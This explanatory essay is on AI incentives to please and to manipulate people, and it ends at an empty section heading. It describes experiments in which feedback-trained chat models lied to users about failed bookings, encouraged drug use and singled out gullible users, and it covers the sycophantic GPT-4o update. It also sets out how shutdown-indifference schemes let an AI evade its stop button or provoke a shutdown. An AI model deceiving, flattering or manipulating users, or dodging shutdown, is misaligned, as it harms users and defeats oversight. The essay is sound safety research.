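# AI objectives that ignore the system's own influence on people's wishes, and the lost incentive to please them

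## Why people's reactions give an AI reasons to please and to manipulate

Developers build many AI systems to maximise a score that depends on how people react. A recommender system, which picks the next video or article, may collect a point for every click. A chatbot may learn from users' ratings of its answers. Even a system whose score has nothing to do with ratings depends on people if they can switch it off, because it usually scores nothing more once it is off. In each case the system can raise its score by doing what people like, but also by changing what they like or hiding what they would object to.

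Some researchers have proposed removing the second kind of gain by having the AI plan as if its actions had no effect on what people want or decide. Such an AI has no reason to manipulate people or to seek their approval, so any reason to treat them well has to come from another part of its design.

An AI's *objective* is the quantity that its developers build or train it to maximise. Decision theorists call this a utility function. Machine-learning systems often collect their score step by step, and researchers call the score for each step a *reward*. A *policy* is the rule that determines what a system does given what it has observed, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected score. Claims about incentives are claims about optimal policies. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which often has an incentive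 to capture the opponent's queen. If the program is good enough at reaching its goal, one can predict that it will try to capture the queen without examining the program's internals. Such predictions can be wrong, and it takes experiments to find out whether a given trained system acts on an incentive.

Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that if an AI's goal involves any steps that go through its programmers or users, then by default the AI has an incentive to "optimize" those people along with everything else. Obedience doesn't remove this incentive, because an AI that carries out users' instructions will forecast more success in the futures where it receives easier instructions.

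### Reading incentives off a causal graph

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem. It has a node for the decision, one for the score and one for each relevant thing in the world. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly affects the second, and the arrows never form a loop.

Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer to explain the idea. The lecturer must decide whether to put a lecture online and cares about the students' test results. The decision affects the results both directly and through attendance. Attendance also depends on student illness and the number of graduate students in the class, which the decision doesn't affect. The lecturer also knows what reviewers thought of a recent paper, which has no bearing on the test.

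Attendance and test results are the only variables the lecturer has reason to use the decision to control. Controlling student illness would be useful, but the lecturer has no means to do it. Controlling the paper reviews would be neither possible nor useful. The general rule, which can be called the path criterion, is that a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the score. Carey and colleagues proved this for diagrams with a single decision. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls such an incentive an *instrumental control incentive*, because the agent would control the variable to get a higher score.

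The rule is based on a definition that uses *counterfactuals*. A counterfactual is what would happen if one variable took a chosen value and everything else followed from that. Suppose the lecturer keeps the lecture offline, but attendance changes to what it would have been with the lecture online. If the expected test results differ from those with the original attendance, the decision can affect the score through attendance.

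In symbols, let $U$ be the score, $X$ the variable in question and $X_d$ the value that $X$ would take under some alternative decision $d$. Then $U_{X_d}$ is the score when $X$ has that value and everything else proceeds from the decision that the agent actually makes. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation that the agent could face and some alternative $d$ for which

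$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{X_d}\right] \neq \mathbb{E}\left[U\right],$$

where both expectations are conditional on what the agent observes in that situation.

*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, gives an easier way to picture a control incentive. It splits the agent's decision into two copies, one that affects the world only through the variable and one that acts by every other route. The agent has a control incentive on that variable if the first copy can change the score. A designer who wants the AI to have no such incentive on people's wishes cuts the link by scoring the AI as if the copy that acts through those wishes were fixed at a default setting.

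If a single-decision diagram has no path, the criterion rules out an incentive, whatever the numbers. If there is a path, an incentive is possible, but the graph doesn't show whether it exists or how strong it is. The criterion is also harder to apply when more than one component is learning. Everitt and colleagues describe a common training setup in which one component, the actor, chooses actions to score well with a second, the critic, while the critic learns to predict the actual reward. The actor does not meet the single-decision definition of a control incentive on the world, but it behaves as if it were trying to control the world and collect more reward. A missing path is therefore reassuring only if nothing outside the diagram adapts in a way that restores the path.

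### What it can mean to respond to people

Asking an AI to respond to what people want means asking for three different things, and a designer may want the first without the third.

An AI can use a person's wish as information. Everitt and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who checks the weather forecast before deciding whether to water his lawn. His decision responds to the weather, which he cannot change. In the lecture example, the lecturer can likewise see the number of graduate students and has reason to take it into account, but cannot change it. The technical name for this kind of reason to respond is a *response incentive*. An AI can treat a person's request in the same way, as evidence about which outcome would score well, so the causal arrow runs from the wish to the decision.

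When an AI's score depends on how a person reacts to its decisions, the AI has an incentive to please, which means acting well in order to win approval. It also has an incentive to manipulate, which means changing what the person wants, believes or decides in order to get a better reaction.

Ward, Everitt and colleagues show that it takes little to create this path. A person has to see an AI's behaviour before rating it, so the behaviour can affect the person and, through them, the rating that serves as the AI's score. An accurate summary can earn a good rating, but so can one that sounds credible and leaves out key points. A recommender can raise engagement by finding what a user enjoys or by influencing the user's preferences and mood. The researchers add that the incentive exists even when the interaction lasts a single step, although longer interactions strengthen it.

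With better supervision, an AI can still influence its feedback by changing the human rater's preferences. Ward and colleagues consider giving the rater a helper AI that points out inaccuracies and warns of attempts at manipulation. This may well make manipulation harder, but the AI in training then has a reason to deceive the helper as well.

A designer who hopes to remove the incentive to manipulate people but keep the incentive to please them needs a finer diagram, with separate nodes for a person's preferences and their judgement of a particular result. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) takes a similar approach and describes preferences as a "delicate" part of the world, hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Coarser designs cut the whole path through people's reactions, which also removes the incentive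 to seek their approval.

An AI can use a person's current wishes as information for a decision and also have an incentive to change that person's later wishes. The two are separate nodes in the diagram because the current wishes come before the decision and the later ones come after it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes how this could happen in a product. A model that learns a user's tastes in order to serve them also learns which arguments and emotional appeals work best on that user. Over a long interaction, it might shift the user's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing only to follow them.

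Farquhar and colleagues point out that an AI without a control incentive may still change people's preferences systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else. Preferences also change without any AI. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural and objects to shifts that are large or rapid and that the system itself drives, especially when they leave the person worse off. Carroll, Foote and colleagues, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that an account of alignment has to specify which kinds of influence are acceptable. Removing the control incentive takes away one reason for an AI to manipulate people, but it doesn't settle which influence is acceptable or prevent accidental influence.

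### Three plans and a stop button

A small example with made-up numbers illustrates the trade-off. An AI can choose among three plans, and it scores 0 if people stop it. The considerate plan scores 9 if people let it run, but they stop it with probability 0.1. The second plan openly does something people dislike. It scores 10 if people let it run, but they stop it with probability 0.9. The third plan does the same disliked thing but conceals it. Concealment takes some effort, so this plan scores 9.5, and nobody stops it.

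| Plan | Worth if people let it run | Chance that people stop it | Value to an ordinary maximiser | Value to an AI that ignores its effect on the stop | The same AI, with 2 subtracted for doing what people dislike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |
| Disliked, open | 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Disliked, concealed | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

An ordinary maximiser multiplies each plan's worth by the chance that people will let the AI carry it out, and so it chooses to conceal. If it can't conceal, it chooses the considerate plan, which scores 8.1 against 1 for the remaining alternative. The threat of being stopped therefore makes the AI behave well when concealment is impossible, but gives it a reason to conceal when it can. Concealment still beats the considerate plan as long as people see through it and stop the AI less than about 15 per cent of the time.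 If supervisors catch it more often than that, the AI behaves considerately for as long as they keep doing so.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a closely related example. An agent can go directly to a target or first make a detour that prevents shutdown signals from reaching it. The agent does best under its original goal by going directly and rejecting any signal. If it has to accept signals, the detour is the best option and the direct path is the worst, because the shutdown arrives before the agent reaches the target.

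Now suppose that the AI with three plans ignores its own effect on whether people stop it, and treats the chance of a stop as the same for every plan. Unless a stop is certain, that chance reduces all three values by the same factor and keeps their order the same, so the AI can simply compare 9, 10 and 9.5. Researchers call an objective *indifferent* to a variable when the AI can neither gain nor lose by influencing it, and this AI is indifferent to people's decision to stop it. It openly does what people dislike, because concealment would lose it half a point and consideration a whole point, with no gain in return from either.

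The pseudonymous writer tailcalled stated this trade-off in *Stop button* (2021), a post proposing a design of this type. An AI that assumes it has no influence over the stop button gets no incentive from the button to manipulate people, and for the same reason it gets none to please them. If designers want the AI to please people, they have to write that into the goal it pursues while it runs.

People can see the open plan and have a 0.9 chance of stopping it, even though the AI disregards that chance. The ordinary maximiser's concealed plan, by contrast, runs to completion. Someone who mainly fears an irreversible disaster might gladly accept this trade-off. But a system that people have to stop nine times in ten is not much use to them, and in the tenth case they get the plan they disliked.

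*Explicit encoding* means putting what people want into the objective itself, by writing it down or by having the AI learn it. If the objective subtracts 2 for doing what people dislike, the AI that ignores its effect on the stop values the considerate plan at 9, the open plan at 8 and the concealed plan at 7.5, so it chooses the considerate plan. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, because the open plan was worth only 1 more than the considerate one before the penalty. The ordinary maximiser would need a penalty above 1.4, because the penalty must also offset the risk of a stop, which remains under the considerate plan but not under the concealed one. With a penalty of 1.2, then, the AI that ignores its effect on the stop is considerate, while the ordinary maximiser chooses the concealed plan. With a penalty below 1, both AIs do what people dislike, but only the ordinary maximiser hides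 it.

What triggers the penalty matters even more. In the example, the AI loses 2 points for doing what people dislike, whether or not they find out. Suppose the designer penalizes complaints instead. The concealed plan draws no complaints, so the values become 9, 8 and 9.5, and concealment scores highest again. The AI still ignores its effect on the stop button, but its score now depends on people's reactions through their complaints.

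It is hard to keep people's wants in an AI's objective while keeping their reactions out. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* observes that many reward functions could pass for "satisfy human preferences" as long as the AI has no influence over people's values, but that they reward very different behaviour once it does. Many of them would favour turning a person into a yes-man who agrees to anything the AI suggests. Anyone assessing an objective that ignores the AI's influence on people therefore has to find out which causal link it removes, what good behaviour is lost as a result, and how people's wants re-enter the score without restoring the incentive to manipulate.

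## Language models trained on users' approval

A company that runs a chatbot can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free and train the model to give more of the answers they liked. This leaves intact the path from the model's answer, through the user's reaction, to the score. By the path criterion, the setup therefore allows both an incentive to please users and an incentive to manipulate them.

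The best-known symptom is *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In experiments, models trained on approval have also lied to users and encouraged them to make harmful choices.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and the training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The model had already gone through safety training before the experiment.

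In each round, the model held conversations with simulated users, and a second language model rated the answers from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single examples marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs of answers. They repeated this with each updated model until the ratings levelled off.

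The conversations covered four kinds of task, and another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated about 128,000 opening situations for them. In the therapy task, users describe a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft, express a strong wish to give in to it, and reward a chatbot that supports them. The trained model learned to give this support, and told a recovering heroin user that a small hit before a stressful evening at his restaurant was a great idea.

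In the booking task, the model tries to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give bad ratings when they hear about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or to cast doubt on whether the user should book.

In the advice task, the user is unsure whether to do something risky, and the simulation estimates from the model's answer how likely they are to do it. Users who go ahead have a good experience and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model can get higher ratings by persuading them to do it. It learned to leave out the drawbacks. When an organ transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of anti-rejection medication, the model told them to trust their gut.

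In the political task, users with views from socialist to alt-right asked for the model's opinion. The model often agreed with them even before training, and afterwards it agreed with the most extreme views, including a user's suggestion that violence is sometimes necessary in politics.

The original model had almost always behaved acceptably, except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This surprised the researchers, because KTO discovers new behaviour only through random sampling, and the best-rated answers often went directly against the model's safety training. They saw the same pattern in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

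The trained model exploited what users couldn't see in the booking task and influenced what they decided to do in the advice task, without having to change their lasting preferences in either. Williams and colleagues call this *feedback gaming* and reserve the word "tampering" for deeper changes, such as changes in a person's values. Their main experiments used conversations of only one or two turns. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm. The results are therefore little evidence about slow changes in what people want, but they show that a shorter planning horizon doesn't protect users if the model can get a better rating by misleading someone in a single answer.

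### Singling out susceptible users

Many people who talk to a chatbot about an addiction would rate a difficult truth more highly than encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into those who would reward harmful support, whom they call "gameable", and those who wouldn't. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot with a memory might keep. The notes suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

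Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful advice and to behave properly with everyone else. The researchers give the example of a chef who has shouted at his staff and wife and wants to control his anger. Two versions of him, one independent and one gullible, send the same message. The trained model offers to help the independent chef explore the causes of his anger, but tells the gullible one that his staff and family are to blame and that his wife should be more submissive.

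A simple calculation shows why the notes matter so much. Suppose that flattering a gameable user gains $g$ points compared with giving good advice, and that flattering anyone else loses $l$ points. If $p$ is the probability that a user is gameable, given what the model can see, flattery pays on average when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{l}{g}.$$

With 2 per cent gameable users and no notes, the left side is 1/49, so flattery is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 49 times the loss. If some trait is 100 times as common among gameable users as among the rest, the left side rises to about 2 for users with that trait, and flattery is worthwhile even if the gain is only half the loss. The model can't change the trait and uses it only as information, but that is enough to make manipulation worthwhile.

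The cue a model uses to target users doesn't have to be related to gullibility. Williams and colleagues describe several variations in the 2024 preprint of their paper, in which half of the users were gameable. In one, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the gameable users faster than it had with the original notes. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In another variation, the two groups began with identical notes and messages, so the model had to work out during the conversation which users were gameable. It gave harmful answers in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and in 20 per cent of conversations with the others. On the most harmful topics, where an AI judge easily recognised harm, the rate for gameable users reached 100 per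 cent.

Williams and colleagues point out that a model trained with paid raters usually has no information about the individual rater who will score it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Raters who converse with the model themselves are an exception, because the conversation reveals something about them.

All of this evidence comes from simulated users. It can show that training produces manipulation when the feedback rewards it, but not how many real people give such feedback. The harm rates depend partly on how Williams and colleagues instructed the simulator. They acknowledge that some of the setup is unrealistic, such as a booking tool that consistently fails and risky choices that turn out well. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users reward harmful answers, since the model can find that minority. This is a good argument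 that the danger is real, although real users may give fainter cues and less consistent ratings than a language model does. They also cite a lower-stakes experiment by Wen and others, who found that training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the user ratings while preventing the harm. They first mixed standard safety examples into each round of training, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the data.

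Adding safety data to the training improved the model's results on public safety tests. One test measures how far a model changes its quiz answers to fit the user's stated opinion, and higher scores mean more sycophancy. The original model scored 0.14. The therapy model trained with safety data scored 0.06, although it still encouraged users' harmful behaviour. The model that had learned to target 2 per cent of users scored 0.13, so the test would not have distinguished it from a harmless one. This is probably because the test questions contain nothing to suggest a gameable user. The harmful behaviour also extended beyond the training tasks, as the model from the advice task lied about bookings too.

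The other approach used a separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before they could count as good examples. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

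The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and political tasks, it removed most of the bad examples, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking and advice tasks, it often missed subtle pressure. Booking was the most troubling case. The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive. The model stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from making them. When one user considering a film festival pass said that subtitles might be tiring, the model agreed and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning that the booking system had failed.

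Filters and safety data leave the incentive in place. The model still gets more reward when users are happier, so blocking one way of misleading them strengthens the incentive to use the next best one. Reading the model's reasoning can give some warning. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Quite often, the reasoning also showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user for that supposed benefit. The researchers don't conclude from this that the model intended to manipulate people, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

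### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably made this worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's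 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post about the withdrawal, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

This account fits the experiment with simulated users but is weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published results that separate their effects. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

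None of the tests OpenAI ran before deployment measured sycophancy. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But a trial that measures whether people like a model can't show that it has learned to please them too much. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had therefore been both a reward in training and a reason to release the model.

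The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it would let some users volunteer to test models earlier.

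OpenAI's other plans kept user feedback in the training. The company said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and offer more personalization. A long-term measure can catch advice that people come to regret, but it still measures how people react, and it rewards a model for influence that takes longer to work. Personalization lets users ask for blunter answers, but having more information about users also gives a model more cues about which of them respond to flattery.

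### Sycophancy in 2026

Sycophancy is still common in tests published in 2026, but user approval may not be its main source. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it at each stage of training in three small open models. Developers first train a *base* model to predict text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they train it to imitate selected answers to instructions. In *preference training*, they then train it to favour the kind of answer that raters preferred over an alternative. Two of the models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, then went through reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers.

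Yang and colleagues used three tests of sycophancy, all scored as percentages, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy. In the pushback test, a user disputes the model's answer to a maths or medical question, and the score is how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. In the opinion test, the model chooses between two positions, and the score is how often it picks the one that fits the user's stated beliefs, so a model choosing at random would score about 50. In the advice test, the score is how often the model reassures users, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

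| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
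| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning raised the advice scores much more, by 27 to 35 points. OLMo 3's opinion score had the biggest late increase, rising almost 12 points after preference training had finished.

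Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In every model, the four datasets with the strongest activation came from supervised fine-tuning. They describe this as suggestive, not proof of a cause. They conclude that developers' choice of training data may contribute more to sycophancy than people's preferences do.

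These results don't contradict the experiment with simulated users. Repeatedly rewarding a model for whatever its latest users liked gives it many more chances to discover what works on them than preference training on a fixed set of comparisons does. Some approval may also enter through imitation. According to OpenAI's account, answers for supervised fine-tuning can come from existing models. If those models had learned to flatter, a new model could copy the habit without receiving any ratings. Yang and colleagues didn't test this possibility.

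The study covers only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters because it needed a saved copy of each model from every stage. It can't establish what causes sycophancy in the much larger models behind commercial chatbots, though Yang and colleagues cite several recent studies that found sycophancy in state-of-the-art systems. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes work by Cheng and others, who found that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than people do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical. Other research that Yang and colleagues review suggests that sycophantic models make their users more dependent, more extreme in their attitudes and more overconfident.

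The results imply that removing the reward for approval from an AI's objective takes away a reason to flatter, but a model may still flatter people because it learned to do so by imitation.

### The cost of removing the ratings

OpenAI describes its thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, such as a wrong answer or one that missed the point of the question. Users know things about their own needs that no test written in advance will cover, and a developer who stops training on their ratings gives up an easy way to teach the model about those needs.

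In the therapy experiment, a single reward signal led the model to give good advice to most users and dangerous advice to a few, because that combination earned the best ratings overall. When ratings are the entire score, as they were there, reducing their weight doesn't change which behaviour scores best. When other signals count against flattery, as OpenAI's main reward did, reducing the weight of ratings can help, but it also weakens the model's incentive to do what users rightly value but the other signals miss.

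A developer could instead stop training on ratings and have staff read the complaints, work out what went wrong and write better examples. The model would then get no direct reward for pleasing users, and the developer would still use much of the information in their feedback. This is slower and more expensive, and it relies on staff noticing when a popular answer was bad. Approval can also still influence the model if the developer trains several versions and releases the one users like best. That selects for whatever wins approval, including flattery, even though no version was rewarded for it in training.

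## Shutdown indifference and oracles scored on unread answers

An AI that people can switch off has the same incentives to please and manipulate them as a chatbot trained on ratings. One group of proposals aims to remove these incentives by compensating the AI for whatever it would lose by being switched off.

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose goals nobody fully understands. Someone holds a detonator, ready to blow the AI up if it turns against people. A capable AI would get round this by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed leaving the AI's goals alone but making an explosion worth exactly as much to it as success. If the AI then turned against people, it would most likely leave the explosives in place, because a plan that doesn't involve seizing them is simpler and less likely to fail.

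Armstrong didn't expect indifference to make the AI behave well. He wanted the explosives to work if it behaved badly.

### Compensating the AI for a stop

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied the idea with a shutdown button. They call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when people try to correct it or switch it off, and doesn't manipulate them to avoid this. In their model, the AI acts, people press the button or don't, and the AI acts again. The designers supply a utility function $U_N$ for the AI's normal task, which may contain mistakes, and another, $U_S$, which rewards shutting down. The AI should pursue $U_N$ unless someone presses the button, in which case it should switch to $U_S$. It should neither prevent a press nor cause one, and any system it builds should obey the button too.

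A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't make an AI indifferent to being stopped. In the three-plan example, the AI scored 0 if it was stopped, so it chose to conceal what it was doing. Suppose it instead scores 12 for shutting down when people press the button. The open plan, which people stop nine times in ten, is now worth 11.8, and a plan that provoked people into stopping it every time would be worth 12. If the reward is too low, the AI has a reason to avoid the button, and if it is too high, the AI has a reason to misbehave until somebody presses it. Even a well-chosen reward can become wrong when circumstances change. Soares and colleagues point out that an AI that wins the lottery then has more to lose from being stopped.

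Their version of utility indifference therefore adjusts the reward to each action $a$ that the AI might take before people decide:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button,} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody presses it,} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

The adjustment pays the AI what it would expect from its normal task without a press, and takes away what it would expect to score for shutting down. To see the effect, let $p(a)$ be the chance of a press after action $a$. The expected score is

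$$\mathbb{E}[U; a] = (1-p(a))\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] + p(a)\left(\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a] + f(a)\right).$$

Substituting for $f(a)$ turns the last bracket into $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a]$. Both terms then contain the same expectation, $p(a)$ drops out, and

$$\mathbb{E}[U; a] = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a].$$

Before people decide whether to press the button, the AI therefore acts exactly like one that pursues $U_N$ and is certain that nobody will press it. If somebody does press it, the AI can no longer change $f(a)$, so it maximises $U_S$ and shuts down.

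In the three-plan example, the compensation for a stop is 9 under the considerate plan, 10 under the open plan and 9.5 under the concealed one, so the AI chooses the open plan unless the designers write a preference for consideration into $U_N$.

Soares and colleagues are sceptical of simply penalising deception and manipulation in an AI that gains from them, because the AI would then have a reason to search for kinds of influence that the penalties don't cover. Utility indifference is meant to remove the gain, although the AI will still act on any mistake in $U_N$ until somebody presses the button.

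### Problems with the compensation

The AI has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it needs helper software for the open plan. Writing software that obeys the button lowers its score by 0.1 points, while writing software that ignores the button doesn't lower it. Suppose also that $U_S$ subtracts 5 points if the helper keeps running after a press. This penalty has no effect, because the compensation rises from 10 to 15 to offset it. The AI's expected score is 10 with the helper that ignores the button and 9.9 with the one that obeys, so it builds the one that ignores it. Soares and colleagues prove that the AI makes this choice no matter how few points it gains or how large the penalty is. For the same reason, it won't give up any points to repair a broken button.

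They consider this problem hard to fix because it follows from the compensation's purpose. An AI that has to behave exactly like one that expects no press can't also spend effort preparing for a press.

The compensation can also give the AI a reason to get itself shut down. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score *given no press* is 10. The AI receives that same amount as compensation when the arm presses the button, so it gets 10 either way and therefore builds the arm.

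An AI that can't reach its own button could get the same result by committing itself to do something destructive whenever events go badly by its own standards, so that people stop it. It also has a reason to manipulate people if they tend to stop it just when things are going well by those standards. Utility indifference removes the gain from changing the overall chance of a stop, but the AI can still gain by influencing *when* people stop it.

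The result also depends on when the AI calculates its compensation. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that sets the compensation to the value the AI expects when it reaches the button. This can leave the AI with a reason to take a route that avoids the button, or to turn itself into an agent without a button. Carey suggests using the value the AI would have expected if it had avoided shutdown.

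An AI that can rewrite itself may not keep the compensation, because deleting it would neither raise nor lower the AI's expected reward, as Armstrong and O'Rourke note in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017). They suggest making the deduction slightly too small, so the agent would lose a little expected reward by removing the scheme. Armstrong had already warned that a self-improving AI might keep the indifference but undermine its purpose, for example by placing more value on turning against people in situations the compensation doesn't cover.

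Even an obedient AI needs a definition of shutting down. Soares and colleagues ask whether an AI halfway through constructing a building should stop its heavy machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or take down what it has built, which would keep it running for hours or days more.

### Fixing the odds of a stop

The problem with the coin arises because the AI conditions on whether the button is pressed. With the arm in place, an unpressed button is evidence that the coin landed heads. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might help, because forcing the button to stay up gives the AI no evidence about the coin.

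Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, describes a design that works this way, which later writers call *causal indifference*. Imagine a three-sided die whose result the AI never sees. With a tiny probability $\epsilon$, a hidden mechanism holds the button up whatever anyone does. With the same probability, the mechanism presses the button by itself. Otherwise the button works normally. The AI scores only in the two rare cases, so it maximises

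$$\epsilon\left(q\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{no press})] + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{press})]\right),$$

where $\mathrm{do}$ means that something outside the AI's control sets the button. The designer chooses the weight $q$, which no action of the AI can change. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in the cases that count, so the AI has no reason to do either. Because it can't tell those cases from ordinary ones, it also shuts down when a person presses the button.

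The AI now gains nothing by building the arm, because with the button held up, the coin still lands tails half the time and the AI still expects 5. The AI also now prefers the obedient helper software. With $q$ at one half, the disobedient helper is worth half of 10 minus half of 5, which is 2.5, while the obedient helper is worth 4.95. An AI with this objective will give up some value for obedience because it gives real weight to the world in which someone tells it to stop. If $q$ rises above about 0.98, the disobedient helper is worth more again. Taylor notes that setting $q$ very close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference.

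Another option is to set $q$ by the actual chance that people leave the button alone, but this chance depends on what the AI does. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, a related forum post, looks for an action that the AI wouldn't want to change if the state of the button stayed the same. In the post's example with four actions, no single action passes this test, so the AI has to randomize between two of them, with odds that make both equally good given the resulting chance of a press.

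Taylor raises two problems with causal indifference. First, the AI cares only about cases in which people's wish to press the button has no effect on whether it is pressed, so it acts as if the two were unrelated. Second, another agent with ordinary beliefs could offer the AI bets that it would accept and usually lose.

The other problem, which Taylor credits to Yudkowsky, brings back the incentive to manipulate. Suppose people try to press the button, find that it won't go down, and bomb the AI. This is one of the rare cases that count towards the AI's score, so the AI has a reason to stop people from wanting to attack it, perhaps by manipulating them psychologically. In the three-plan example, people try to stop the open plan nine times in ten. If each failed attempt led to an attack that cost the AI a point, the open plan would fall from 10 to 9.1, and the concealed plan would be best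 again at 9.5. Telling people not to use bombs when the button fails might help, but Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic.

Causal indifference cuts the link from the AI's actions to the button, but people can still respond in other ways. A later proposal therefore applies the counterfactual to people's wish to press the button.

A designer can also use a counterfactual to decide what counts as permission. *'Indifference' methods* gives the example of a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns points for serving drinks to people who wear them. A human checks one customer in a hundred. The robot gives everybody a wristband, because it expects 0.99 points per customer that way, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to people who look old enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead reward it according to whether the customer *would* have a wristband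 if the robot always checked identity cards. The robot can't change whether that is true, so it serves only people it believes to be adults. The actual wristband no longer decides who should get a drink, however, so this method doesn't suit designers who want people to control the system by what they actually do.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

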